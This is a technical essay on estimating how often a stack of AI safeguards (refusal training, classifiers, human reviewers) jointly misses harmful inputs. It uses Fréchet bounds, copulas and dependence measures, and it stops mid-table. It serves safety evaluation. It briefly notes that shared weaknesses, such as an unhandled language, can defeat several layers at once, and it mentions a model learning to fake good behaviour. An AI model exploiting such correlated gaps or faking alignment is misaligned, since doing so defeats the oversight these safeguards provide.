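# Bounding the joint failure of AI safeguards with partial knowledge of their dependence

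## What do separate failure rates say about joint failure?

Developers of AI systems usually combine several safeguards to stop a system from helping someone do harm, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and fields such as nuclear power have long used it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's core principles. The safeguards differ in kind. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes automated classifiers alongside human review, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training a model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably while adding monitoring.

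A simple stack has three safeguards: a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, a separate learned classifier that flags harmful-looking exchanges, and a human reviewer who can block what the first two let through. The stack fails on a harmful input only when all three miss it.

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that every safeguard in the stack lets through. The risk depends on the joint miss rate, yet testers often measure safeguards one at a time. Separate results give an upper bound on the joint miss rate, but no lower bound above zero unless the safeguards are very poor. Even the upper bound holds only if all the miss rates refer to the same population of harmful inputs, so a classifier's miss rate on last year's attacks can't be combined with a reviewer's miss rate on this year's.

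### The two-by-two table

Two safeguards, A and B, have miss rates $p$ and $q$ and a joint miss rate $j$. Every harmful input falls into one of four cells: missed by both safeguards, by A only, by B only, or by neither.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | $j$ | $p - j$ | $p$ |
| A catches | $q - j$ | $1 - p - q + j$ | $1 - p$ |
| Total | $q$ | $1 - q$ | $1$ |

Testing each safeguard separately gives the totals in the margins. With those totals and $j$, subtraction gives the other three cells, so a single number fully describes the dependence between two yes/no outcomes. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, make the same point with two overlapping shapes in a Venn diagram, where only the area of the overlap matters, whatever its outline.

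If A and B miss inputs independently, their joint miss rate $j$ is $pq$, which is only one of its possible values. B's conditional miss rate, the fraction of A's misses that B also misses, is $j/p$. Under independence, it equals $q$, B's miss rate on all inputs, so knowing that an input got past A would not help a tester predict whether it will also get past B.

Suppose safeguards A and B each miss 1% of harmful inputs. Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, each misses 100, and all three rows below fit those numbers.

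| Dependence | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| Independence | 1 | 99 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

Testing A and B separately cannot distinguish between these rows, however large the tests are. Choosing a row requires either running both safeguards on the same inputs or arguing for that row on other grounds.

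Engineers have learned to distrust the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Ferson and his co-authors list vibration, flooding and fire among the conditions that can disable several components at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, rejects simply multiplying the failure rates of two barriers when a common cause can defeat both. Two AI safeguards might similarly fail together on a request in a language that neither was trained on. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports correlated misses among language models acting as judges.

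### The Fréchet limits

How far can $j$ stray from $pq$? No cell of the table can hold a negative share. The top left cell requires $j \ge 0$, its two neighbours require $j \le p$ and $j \le q$, and the bottom right cell requires $j \ge p + q - 1$. Together these give

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

No narrower interval would be correct, because any $j$ inside this one gives four non-negative cells that add up to one, and so describes a pair of safeguards that could exist. The ends of the interval are called the Fréchet limits. According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole knew the rule in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the limits are the best possible without information about dependence.

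If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful inputs, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 100. If they fail independently, it is 1 in 10,000. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore overstate the joint miss rate by at most 1 in 10,000, but can understate it by as much as 99 in 10,000. Over a million harmful inputs, the analyst would expect 100 joint misses when there could be as many as 10,000.

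Joint failure is this sensitive to dependence because it requires *all* the safeguards to miss. The share of inputs that at least one of the two misses is $p + q - j$, which stays between 1% and 2% whatever the dependence. Ferson and his co-authors work through a fault tree for a pressure tank in which most of the branches need only one of several faults. The usual calculation, which treats every fault as independent, gives a chance of rupture of about 3.5 in 100,000 per demand. Dropping every assumption about dependence widens that to between 3 and 14 in 100,000, so the true figure could be four times the usual one, compared with a hundred times for the two safeguards.

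The limits extend to $n$ safeguards with miss rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n).$$

The upper limit holds because the inputs that all the safeguards miss are among those that the best one misses. The lower limit follows from counting catches. Safeguard $i$ catches a share $1 - p_i$ of the harmful inputs, so the share that at least one safeguard catches is no more than the sum of these shares, and the rest is a joint miss. Both limits are attainable, as we can see by representing the harmful inputs as a line of length one. If every safeguard misses a stretch that starts at the left end, the shortest stretch is the joint miss, which gives the upper limit. If the stretches that the safeguards catch lie end to end, they leave as little of the line as possible uncovered, which gives the lower limit.

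For three safeguards, the floor rises above zero only when their catch rates add up to less than 100%, so it is zero for any stack worth deploying. More troubling, adding a third safeguard that also misses 1% leaves the ceiling at 1 in 100, even though the joint failure rate assuming independence falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If we know only the separate miss rates, an extra layer lowers the ceiling only if it has a lower miss rate than every existing layer.

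With three safeguards, the table has eight cells, and the separate miss rates leave four quantities undetermined: a joint miss rate for each pair and one for all three. Even proof that every pair is independent would not determine the joint rate for all three. With miss rates of 1%, each pair would miss 1 in 10,000 together, and all three could still miss anywhere from none to 1 in 10,000. The top of that range is a hundred times the product of the three rates.

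### Scores, thresholds and copulas

Many safeguards, such as classifiers, compute a score and block anything that scores above a threshold that their operators choose. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models each layer of a network defence this way, with an anomaly score and a threshold. It assumes that the layers err independently during an attack, so the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates.

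We can treat classifiers, refusal-trained models and human reviewers as safeguards that give every input a suspicion score. For a refusal-trained model, the score could be the probability that it assigns to opening its reply with a refusal. For a reviewer, it could be a confidence rating. A safeguard misses the harmful inputs that score below its threshold, so if we rank harmful inputs by score, a safeguard with miss rate $p$ misses the lowest fraction $p$. Harmless inputs aren't part of this ranking, but they affect where operators set the threshold. Raising it spares ordinary users some false alarms but lets more harmful inputs through.

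Two safeguards rank the same harmful inputs twice. For any fractions $u$ and $v$, let $C(u, v)$ be the share of harmful inputs that lie both in the lowest $u$ by A's score and in the lowest $v$ by B's. This function is the copula of the two scores. Since A misses the lowest $p$ and B the lowest $q$, the joint miss rate is

$$j = C(p, q),$$

and in the example of two 1% miss rates it is $C(0.01, 0.01)$. Some values of a copula follow from its definition. $C(u, 0)$ is zero, and $C(u, 1)$ is $u$, because every input lies in the lowest 100% of B's ranking. Independent scores have $C(u, v) = uv$. The Fréchet limits apply at each pair of thresholds, so every copula lies between $\max(u + v - 1, 0)$ and $\min(u, v)$.

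Two safeguards rank the inputs in the same order if their copula equals the upper limit everywhere, and in opposite orders if it equals the lower limit everywhere. Three rankings cannot all be reverses of one another, because two that both reverse the first must be the same. The lower limit is therefore not a copula for more than two scores, as *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) notes. A stack can still reach the lower limit at any single set of thresholds.

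By Sklar's 1959 theorem, any joint distribution of scores has a copula, and any copula can be combined with any separate distributions to make a valid joint distribution. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, returns to the original French paper and draws out a condition that users of the theorem tend to overlook. If the scores vary continuously, the joint distribution determines the whole copula. If they do not, it determines the copula only at the values that the separate distributions attain. For two safeguards that output only "block" or "allow", the only informative value is $C(p, q)$, the one number missing from the two-by-two table. Infinitely many copulas share that value, and the table gives no grounds for choosing among them.

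### Arguments that multiply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers of safeguards without saying how much each layer helps. It then states the usual claim for layering, that the joint miss rate is the product of the layers' miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025) give a simple version of the argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail.

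They object that if each technique fails exactly when the others do, the risk stays at 0.1 and the nine extra techniques do nothing to reduce it. That figure is the Fréchet upper limit, and it is ten times the risk of using the single good technique. Ten separate failure rates of 0.1 are compatible with both a joint risk of 0.1 and the product of the rates, 10⁻¹⁰, which differ by a factor of a billion. Even a single condition with a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating all ten techniques would by itself raise the risk to ten million times the product.

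"Failure" here means that a technique does not keep an AI system safe, which is broader than letting one input through, but the arithmetic is the same. To judge how much overlap to expect, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early to fake good behaviour. By their reckoning, five of the seven conditions can defeat reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The same five can also defeat the variant in which an AI gives the feedback, and a third method in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They call the analysis exploratory, and it records only whether a technique *could* fail under a condition. Estimating the probability of joint failure would also require data on how often each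 condition arises and how often the techniques then fail.

Concrete designs use the same multiplication. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, considers an attacker who escalates gradually over a conversation and must get past four layers: a filter on meaning, a tracker of the conversation's state, an anomaly detector and a human. It estimates the chances of getting past them at 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.045%. The paper then questions the independence assumption and recomputes with a "correlation factor", reaching 8.2% at the highest setting it tabulates. But if the human misses only 5% of attacks, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 5%, however the layers' failures are related. The formula behind the table moves from the product towards the miss rate of the worst layer (30%), but it should move towards that of the best layer (5%), which is the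 joint rate when the layers' misses overlap completely.

The paper explains the 0.05 by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but an attack that has slipped past the automated layers may never have been flagged. If so, 0.05 is not the reviewer's miss rate over all attacks, and neither the product nor the ceiling can be calculated from it.

In *SAGE*, a control architecture for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) notes that a set of detectors misses no more than its best member does, whatever the dependence between them. Multiplying their miss rates gives the joint miss rate only if the detectors are independent, and he calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Layers that share training data, base models or definitions of what is forbidden will tend to fail together. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision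 Models*, says that risk analysts rarely scrutinize the independence assumption. Ferson and colleagues would make "no assumption" the default instead.

That is safe advice, but for a stack of safeguards it is hard to live with. Under it a second safeguard no better than the first never earns any credit, even if the two were built on quite different principles and have hardly ever missed the same input. Most developers know something about dependence that falls short of independence, and mathematicians have derived tighter versions of the Fréchet limits for such cases, which *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) calls partial dependence uncertainty. For two safeguards that each miss 1%, the question is how far below 1 in 100 each of the following would bring the ceiling, and whether anyone could show that it holds:

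- the direction of the dependence: positive if the joint miss rate is at least the product of the separate rates, negative if it is at most the product;
- positive quadrant dependence, which is positive dependence between the two scores at every pair of thresholds;
- a range for phi, the ordinary correlation between the two yes/no indicators of a miss, or a cap on the conditional miss rate;
- a rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which measures how far the two scores put all harmful inputs in the same order;
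- a copula family, meaning a formula for $C$ with one or a few adjustable parameters;
- knowledge of which inputs are hard, in the form of a difficulty function that gives, for each input, the probability that a safeguard produced by a given process misses it, or of a common cause, a single condition that makes several safeguards miss at once.

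## How much does the direction of dependence tell us?

An analyst may be unable to say how strongly the misses of two safeguards depend on each other, yet feel sure of the direction. Ferson and colleagues show what follows from that, and credit the idea to Williamson's *Probabilistic Arithmetic* (1989). One end of the interval for the joint miss rate $j$ is now the product $pq$, and the other is still a Fréchet limit:

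$$\text{positive: } pq \le j \le \min(p, q), \qquad \text{negative: } \max(0,\, p + q - 1) \le j \le pq.$$

For two safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful inputs, the joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs are as follows.

| Known direction | Fewest joint misses | Most joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Positive | 1 | 100 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 |

When miss rates are low, knowing that two safeguards' failures are positively dependent raises the lower bound on their joint miss rate only slightly, and it leaves the upper bound unchanged. Knowing that the dependence is negative lowers the upper bound from the smaller miss rate to the product of the two, so the larger miss rate determines the gain. If the larger rate is 1%, the upper bound falls by a factor of 100, but if each safeguard misses half of all attacks, it falls only from 50% to 25%.

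The same formulas work when the separate rates are themselves uncertain. Ferson and his co-authors take one event with a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and another with a probability between 0.00025 and 0.00035. With no assumption about dependence, the chance of both is at most 3.5 in 10,000. Assuming positive dependence does not change that limit, while assuming negative dependence lowers it by a factor of 400, to 8.75 in 10 million. Bignozzi, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2015), in *Reducing model risk via positive and negative dependence assumptions*, find a similar pattern for losses on a financial portfolio. Assuming positive dependence improves the lower estimate of the risk but not the upper estimate, and assuming negative dependence improves the upper estimate.

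The higher floor is still useful when someone has multiplied the safeguards' miss rates, because it makes the product the best case. Suppose two positively dependent safeguards each have a 1% miss rate. Their joint miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, so a developer can tell without a joint test that they don't meet a target of at most 1 in 100,000. If the target is 1 in 1,000, knowing that dependence is positive isn't enough to tell whether they meet it, since the joint rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Knowing that dependence is positive can therefore refute a claim that a stack is safe enough, but can't establish one.

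Positive dependence does lower the ceiling when a single error is enough to cause a failure. For example, a stack wrongly blocks a harmless request if either safeguard raises a false alarm. If each does so on 1% of harmless requests, the stack blocks at most 2% of them, or at most 1.99% if the false alarms are positively dependent, which is too small a difference to matter.

### Reasons for expecting one direction

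Engineers usually argue for a direction of dependence from the parts' histories. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components with similar manufacturing and repair histories, such as parts from a single vendor, could only be positively dependent. Kotz and Soong (1977), in *On Measures of Dependence*, add that machine parts usually last longer when assembled. In AI, Eslamimehr makes the same argument about detectors that share training data or a base model.

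The usual reason for negative dependence is a trade-off. Kotz and Soong give the example of biological populations that compete for limited resources. Ferson and colleagues imagine two redundant safety systems, one of which always responds first to a certain kind of event. If responding causes wear, the first system ages while the second stays in good condition, and the two may fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

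The closest equivalent for AI safeguards is probably specialisation. Suppose half of all harmful inputs are text and half are images. Safeguard A misses 2% of images and no text, while safeguard B misses 2% of text and no images. Each misses 1% of harmful inputs overall, and they never miss the same input. Ahmed, Langberg, León and colleagues (1978) give an abstract example with this structure in *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence*. Two variables are independent once a third is known, but they are negatively dependent overall because the third pushes them in opposite directions.

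That kind of argument is fragile, because the direction of dependence is the net result of everything that affects both safeguards. Suppose one harmful input in a thousand is in a language that neither safeguard handles well, and each misses half of those inputs, independently of the other. Their misses on all other inputs never overlap, and their overall miss rates remain at 1%. Together they then miss 2.5 harmful inputs in 10,000, more than the 1 in 10,000 that independence would give, so a shared weakness on 0.1% of harmful inputs is enough to make the dependence positive.

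Negative dependence is a very strong claim about good safeguards. If A and B each miss 1% of harmful inputs, negative dependence means that B catches at least 99 of every 100 harmful inputs that get past A. Anyone who claims this has to explain why inputs that A missed are no harder than average for B. The safeguards' design can make the claim plausible, but only joint measurements can show that no shared weakness outweighs the effect of that design.

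### Positive quadrant dependence

So far the direction has concerned a single pair of thresholds. Operators move thresholds, and a direction that holds at one setting need not hold at the next. Erich Lehmann's 1966 definition of positive quadrant dependence, which Kimeldorf and Sampson (1989), in *A Framework for Positive Dependence*, take as one of their main examples, covers every setting. In terms of the copula, it requires

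$$C(u, v) \ge uv \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

The name comes from a plot of every harmful input, with A's score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The two thresholds divide the plot into four quadrants, and the joint misses lie in the lower left one. Kotz and Soong prove that if the condition holds for this quadrant, joint catches are also at least as common as under independence, and inputs that only one safeguard misses are at most as common. This is because, when the row and column totals of the two-by-two table are fixed, any excess in the joint-miss cell adds the same amount to the joint-catch cell and subtracts it from each of the other two.

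Positive quadrant dependence does not extend to bands of scores between two thresholds. Kotz and Soong construct a small table that satisfies the condition everywhere but has a band where the joint share is below the product of the separate shares. So if a developer sends only inputs with middling scores to a further check, positive quadrant dependence over all inputs does not establish how the scores are related within that band.

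In an example from Kimeldorf and Sampson, the direction of dependence can change with the thresholds. If we read their two variables as suspicion scores A and B, 45% of inputs score 0 on A and 0.5 on B, another 45% score 0.5 on A and 1 on B, and the remaining 10% score 1 on A and 0 on B. The scores have a positive covariance.

| A's threshold | B's threshold | A misses | B misses | Product | Both miss |
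|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 45% | 55% | 24.75% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

The dependence is strongly positive at the first setting and as negative as possible at the second. Wassily Hoeffding's 1940 formula, which Kotz and Soong prove, explains how this can happen. The covariance of two scores equals the difference between the joint share and the product, added up over all pairs of thresholds. The total can be positive even if the difference is negative at some pairs, perhaps including the pair that operators use.

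Testers can count misses most easily at lax thresholds, where misses are more common. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful inputs at a lax setting and miss 3% together, their dependence there is positive. To infer from this that it is also positive at the strict setting, where each misses 1%, a tester needs an assumption such as positive quadrant dependence.

At any one setting, however, the stronger condition gives no narrower interval than positive dependence at that setting alone. Consider the copulas

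$$C_w(u, v) = (1 - w)\,uv + w \min(u, v), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Each $C_w$ is at least $uv$ everywhere, so it describes scores with positive quadrant dependence. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the joint miss rate $C_w(p, q)$ takes every value from $pq$ to $\min(p, q)$. If both miss rates are 1%, it ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, as before.

A more demanding definition of positive dependence wouldn't help either. Kimeldorf and Sampson list seven conditions that a property should meet to count as positive dependence, and two of them require it to include independent variables and variables with the greatest possible overlap. For two safeguards, independence gives the lower end of the interval and the greatest possible overlap gives the upper end, so no property that meets these conditions can narrow the interval.

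### Three safeguards need a stronger condition

With three safeguards, even the lower bound may not hold. Suppose A and B each miss half of all inputs, independently of each other, and C misses an input when exactly one of A and B does (the exclusive-or rule). The four rows below show equally likely cases, and the last column shows a safeguard that does the opposite of C.

| A | B | C | C negated |
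|---|---|---|---|
| catches | catches | catches | misses |
| catches | misses | misses | catches |
| misses | catches | misses | catches |
| misses | misses | catches | misses |

Any two of A, B and C miss together a quarter of the time, as independent safeguards would. But all three never miss together, even though the product of their miss rates is 1/8. If we replace C with its negation, every pair is still independent, and all three miss together with probability 1/4, twice the product. Ahmed and his co-authors give the same counterexample in terms of overlapping sets. So even when every pair is positively dependent, the product of the miss rates is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability that the whole stack misses.

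We can restore the floor by requiring it directly. Scores have positive orthant dependence if, whatever the thresholds, the chance that they all lie on the same side of their thresholds is at least the product of the separate chances. An orthant is the equivalent of a quadrant in three or more dimensions. With more than two scores, the side matters. Ahmed and colleagues state the definition for scores above their thresholds, which for a stack of safeguards concerns joint catches, and note that other writers state it for scores below. One version can hold when the other fails. In the table, A, B and C all catch the same input a quarter of the time, again twice the product, but never all miss the same input. A floor on the joint miss rate therefore requires the version for scores below the thresholds.

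Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, propose a stronger condition that implies both versions. Take any two summaries of the scores that never fall when a score rises, such as the average score and whether at least two safeguards block the input. The scores are *associated* if every such pair of summaries has a covariance of at least zero:

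$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(F(T_1, \dots, T_n),\; G(T_1, \dots, T_n)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all non-decreasing } F \text{ and } G.$$

Let $M_i$ be 1 when safeguard $i$ misses and 0 when it catches. If the scores are associated, so are these indicators, and $M_1$ has a non-negative covariance with the product $M_2 M_3$. The joint miss rate of all three safeguards is therefore at least $p_1$ times the joint miss rate of the second and third. By the same reasoning, the joint miss rate of the second and third is at least $p_2 p_3$, so the floor for all three is $p_1 p_2 p_3$. The scores in the exclusive-or example are not associated, because C never misses when A and B both do, so its indicator has a negative covariance with the product of theirs.

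To test for association, it is enough to check pairs of non-decreasing functions that take only two values. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (Esary and colleagues, 1967) proves this for scores that take finitely many values and extends it to random variables in general. For the yes/no outcomes of two safeguards, only six such functions exist, and the only pair that needs checking is the two outcomes themselves. Positive dependence, positive quadrant dependence and association are therefore equivalent in this case. For three safeguards there are twenty such functions, and the conditions are no longer equivalent.

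Association also still holds after operators remove a safeguard or replace the scores with any non-decreasing functions of them, so they can move thresholds without arguing for it again. According to Ahmed and colleagues, one way to justify the weaker orthant condition is to find a single shared factor, such as input difficulty, that pushes every score the same way and leaves the scores independent once we know its value.

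A product can be a valid bound and still be far from the true value. Esary and his co-authors developed the concept of association to extend a lower bound on the reliability of machines that is calculated by multiplying the reliabilities of groups of parts. They checked the bound on a system that works as long as at least two of its three parts do. The bound is very close to the true reliability when the parts fail separately and repairs are quick. They warn that it can be a poor approximation when two or more parts can fail at the same moment.

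Negative dependence also needs a stronger condition before a third safeguard can lower the bound. If we know only that each pair is negatively dependent, the joint miss rate of all three cannot exceed the product of the two smallest miss rates. With three safeguards at 1%, that ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the same as for two. In *Negative Association of Random Variables*, Joag-Dev and Proschan study a condition that lowers it to the product of all three rates, 1 in a million. It requires that a non-decreasing function of some of the variables never has a positive covariance with a non-decreasing function of the others. Their examples include sampling without replacement, where drawing one item leaves fewer chances to draw the rest. Safeguards seem to have no equivalent, since one safeguard's miss does not use up anything another needs in order to miss.

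## Which limits on correlated misses lower the worst case?

Two safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful inputs can both miss the same 1%, and knowing that their dependence is positive does not lower that maximum. To lower it, an analyst has to limit how strong the dependence can be. Given the separate miss rates, the joint miss rate $j$ determines the whole two-by-two table, so every measure of dependence between the two yes/no outcomes is $j$ on another scale. The analyst can therefore convert a cap on phi, the conditional miss rate or the odds ratio into a cap on $j$. The choice of scale matters most when someone applies a result measured at one pair of miss rates to another pair.

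### Phi

Phi is the correlation between the two safeguards' miss indicators (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch). Ferson and colleagues, who take the idea of correlating events in this way from a 1995 paper by Lucas, rearrange the usual formula to give the joint probability:

$$\varphi = \frac{j - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}, \qquad j = pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

When both miss rates are 1%, the square root is 0.0099. If phi is at most 0.2, the joint miss rate is at most 0.0021, or about 21 in 10,000, compared with 100 in 10,000 when phi has no limit. This reduction is useful, but a correlation of 0.2, which sounds weak, still allows 21 times as many joint misses as independence. Even a phi of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate relative to independence. For the maximum joint miss rate to fall to 1 in 1,000, phi must be no higher than 0.09.

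Phi cannot always reach 1 or −1. Ferson and his co-authors show this with two events that have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. Putting $\varphi = -1$ into the formula gives a joint probability of −0.124, which is impossible. They suggest picturing 1,000 rows with 290 ones in the first column and 220 in the second. Sorting both columns the same way makes the ones overlap as much as possible, which gives the largest possible phi, 0.831. Sorting one column in reverse makes them overlap as little as possible, which gives the smallest, −0.339. Phi equals 1 only if the columns are identical, which is impossible when they have different numbers of ones.

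The general limits come from putting the Fréchet limits into the formula for phi, as an appendix to *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves. If $p$ is the smaller miss rate, the maximum simplifies to

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}.$$

For low miss rates, the maximum phi is close to $\sqrt{p/q}$, so if one safeguard misses a hundred times as often as the other, phi can't exceed about 0.1. Suppose A misses 1% of harmful inputs and B misses 20%. Phi is then at most 0.201, which it reaches when B misses everything A misses. Capping phi at 0.2 allows up to 99.6 joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs, compared with 100 without a cap. When both miss rates were 1%, the same cap cut the maximum number of joint misses by almost a factor of five.

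Low values of phi are just as easy to misread. When two safeguards each have a miss rate of 1%, phi cannot fall below about −0.01, so a value that looks like zero could come from safeguards that never miss the same input.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, object to phi on these grounds, using records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died; of 158 unvaccinated patients, 19 died. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23. But if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated, it would still have been only 0.28. They conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, which is a different question from how strongly one depends on the other. Among the measures they prefer is Cole's coefficient, which for positive dependence is phi divided by its maximum, and which comes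 to 0.83 for the smallpox data. A cap of $w$ on Cole's coefficient gives

$$j \le pq + w\,\bigl(\min(p,q) - pq\bigr).$$

If two safeguards have miss rates of 1% and 20%, capping this measure at 0.2 lowers the maximum joint miss rate to 36 in 10,000. If their misses were independent, the joint rate would be 20 in 10,000.

A test in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* shows how a cap on phi can fail in practice. Under a bound set in advance, two safeguards counted as close to independent if their phi lay between −0.30 and 0.30. As a control, the study applied this bound to pairs of language-model judges that clearly missed the same cases. One pair passed with a phi of 0.15. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, the first judge missed 8 and the second missed 95 (17%), including 5 of the 8 that the first had missed. At those miss rates, phi cannot exceed 0.27, so the pair would have passed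 even if the second judge had missed all 8. Under the study's own rules, this control result disqualified the bound.

### Conditional miss rates and the beta factor

A developer may find it more natural to claim that B catches at least nine in ten of the harmful inputs that get past A. That is a cap on B's conditional miss rate, and if the cap is $c$, then

$$j \le c\,p.$$

If A's miss rate $p$ is 1% and B misses at most a fraction $c$ = 10% of the inputs that A misses, the joint miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A tester can check the limit $c$ directly by collecting inputs that A misses and running B on them, although a good safeguard misses few inputs.

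When the two safeguards have the same miss rate $p$, the conditional miss rate is $p + \varphi(1-p)$, which is nearly $\varphi$ when $p$ is small. When their miss rates differ, the ceiling on joint misses depends on which safeguard's misses the cap is conditioned on. Suppose A misses 1% of inputs and B misses 20%. Capping B's miss rate among A's misses at 30% limits joint misses to 0.3% of inputs. The same cap on A's miss rate among B's misses gives a ceiling of 6%, which doesn't help because A misses only 1% of inputs. Capping B's miss rate among A's misses below B's overall rate of 20% would imply negative dependence.

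Caps on conditional miss rates can also lower the worst case when a third safeguard is added. If B misses at most a fraction $c_2$ of what A misses, and C misses at most a fraction $c_3$ of what A and B both miss, then $j \le p\,c_2\,c_3$. With $p$ at 1% and both caps at 10%, the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. Caps on pairs of safeguards cannot do this. Three safeguards could each miss 1% of inputs, with a phi of at most 0.2 for every pair, and still all miss the same 21 inputs in 10,000.

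Reliability engineers have long used the beta factor, which is closely related to the conditional miss rate. The handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a model that splits a component's failure probability $Q$ into an independent part, $(1-\beta)Q$, and a part $\beta Q$ in which a common cause disables every component in the group. If two safeguards each miss 1% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 to the joint miss rate. Independent misses that coincide add $0.009^2$, for a total of about 0.00108. The conditional miss rate is therefore 10.8%, slightly above beta, because it includes these coincidences as well as misses from the common cause.

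The model is crude for larger groups because, in it, a common cause disables either all the components or none. Adding a third safeguard therefore barely lowers the estimated chance of joint failure. The NRC's handbook describes a refinement, the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds a factor $\gamma$, the probability that a cause which has already disabled two components also disables a third. The chance that a shared cause disables all three is then $\beta\gamma Q$, which has the same form as $p\,c_2\,c_3$. According to the handbook, the simpler model can still be useful when data on shared failures are scarce.

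### How engineers choose beta

Engineers often have to choose beta before a plant has any failure record. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews the methods for doing this. One of the earliest (Humphreys, 1987) scores a design on eight expert-weighted factors and gives a beta between 0.01% and 30%. The international standard IEC 61508 uses a checklist of about 40 yes/no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology and staff training. For sensors and the valves they control, the answers give a beta between 1% and 10%. The scale is so coarse that separating two components better may not change the result.

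Hauge and his colleagues then worked with staff who knew the equipment to review some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggested betas of 11% to 20% for seven groups of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. SINTEF, the research institute behind the study, has since updated the handbook's values using a much larger set of field data.

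Counting shared failures also takes judgement. In one example, 54 level transmitters had failed without an alarm. Three shared events caused 13 of these failures, disabling nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. Treating each shared event as the failure of a single pair gives 13%. A third method, which assumes the transmitters work in groups of nine, gives 18%.

American nuclear plants have a longer record. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimate that a failure in a redundant pair has about a 2% probability of disabling both components through a shared cause, based on experience from 1997 to 2015, compared with 4% for 1991 to 2005. These figures are averages over very different equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report starting estimates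 that are 40–70% below the general average for pumps and generators, but two to three times higher than average for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water. They also warn that new data are becoming scarce, because recorded shared failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

None of these numbers carries over to a classifier and a human reviewer, but the Norwegian study gives a reason not to choose a cap by judgement. The checklist's range for sensors and valves goes up to 10%, and all seven of the study's suggested values are higher. A developer who assumes that a second safeguard will catch 90% of what the first misses needs to have tested it on those misses.

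### The odds ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds ratio, $\psi$, compares B's odds of missing an input that A missed with its odds of missing one that A caught:

$$\psi = \frac{j\,(1-p-q+j)}{(p-j)(q-j)}.$$

The odds ratio is 1 under independence, and it grows without limit as the overlap approaches its maximum, because one of the factors in the denominator goes to zero. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) points out that the ratio's range does not depend on the separate probabilities, so unequal miss rates do not narrow it as they narrow phi's range.

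To turn an odds ratio into a joint miss rate, multiply out the definition and solve the resulting quadratic equation. For $\psi$ other than 1,

$$j = \frac{S - \sqrt{S^2 - 4\psi(\psi-1)pq}}{2(\psi-1)}, \qquad S = 1 + (p+q)(\psi-1).$$

If two safeguards each have a 1% miss rate and their odds ratio $\psi$ is at most 10, their joint miss rate $j$ is at most 0.00085. When dependence is positive, $j$ is also at most $\psi pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the individual miss rates. This bound is looser, at 0.001 here, but doesn't require solving a quadratic.

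The next table converts each cap into the other measures, for two miss rates of 1%.

| Cap | Most joint misses per 10,000 | Phi | Conditional miss rate | Odds ratio |
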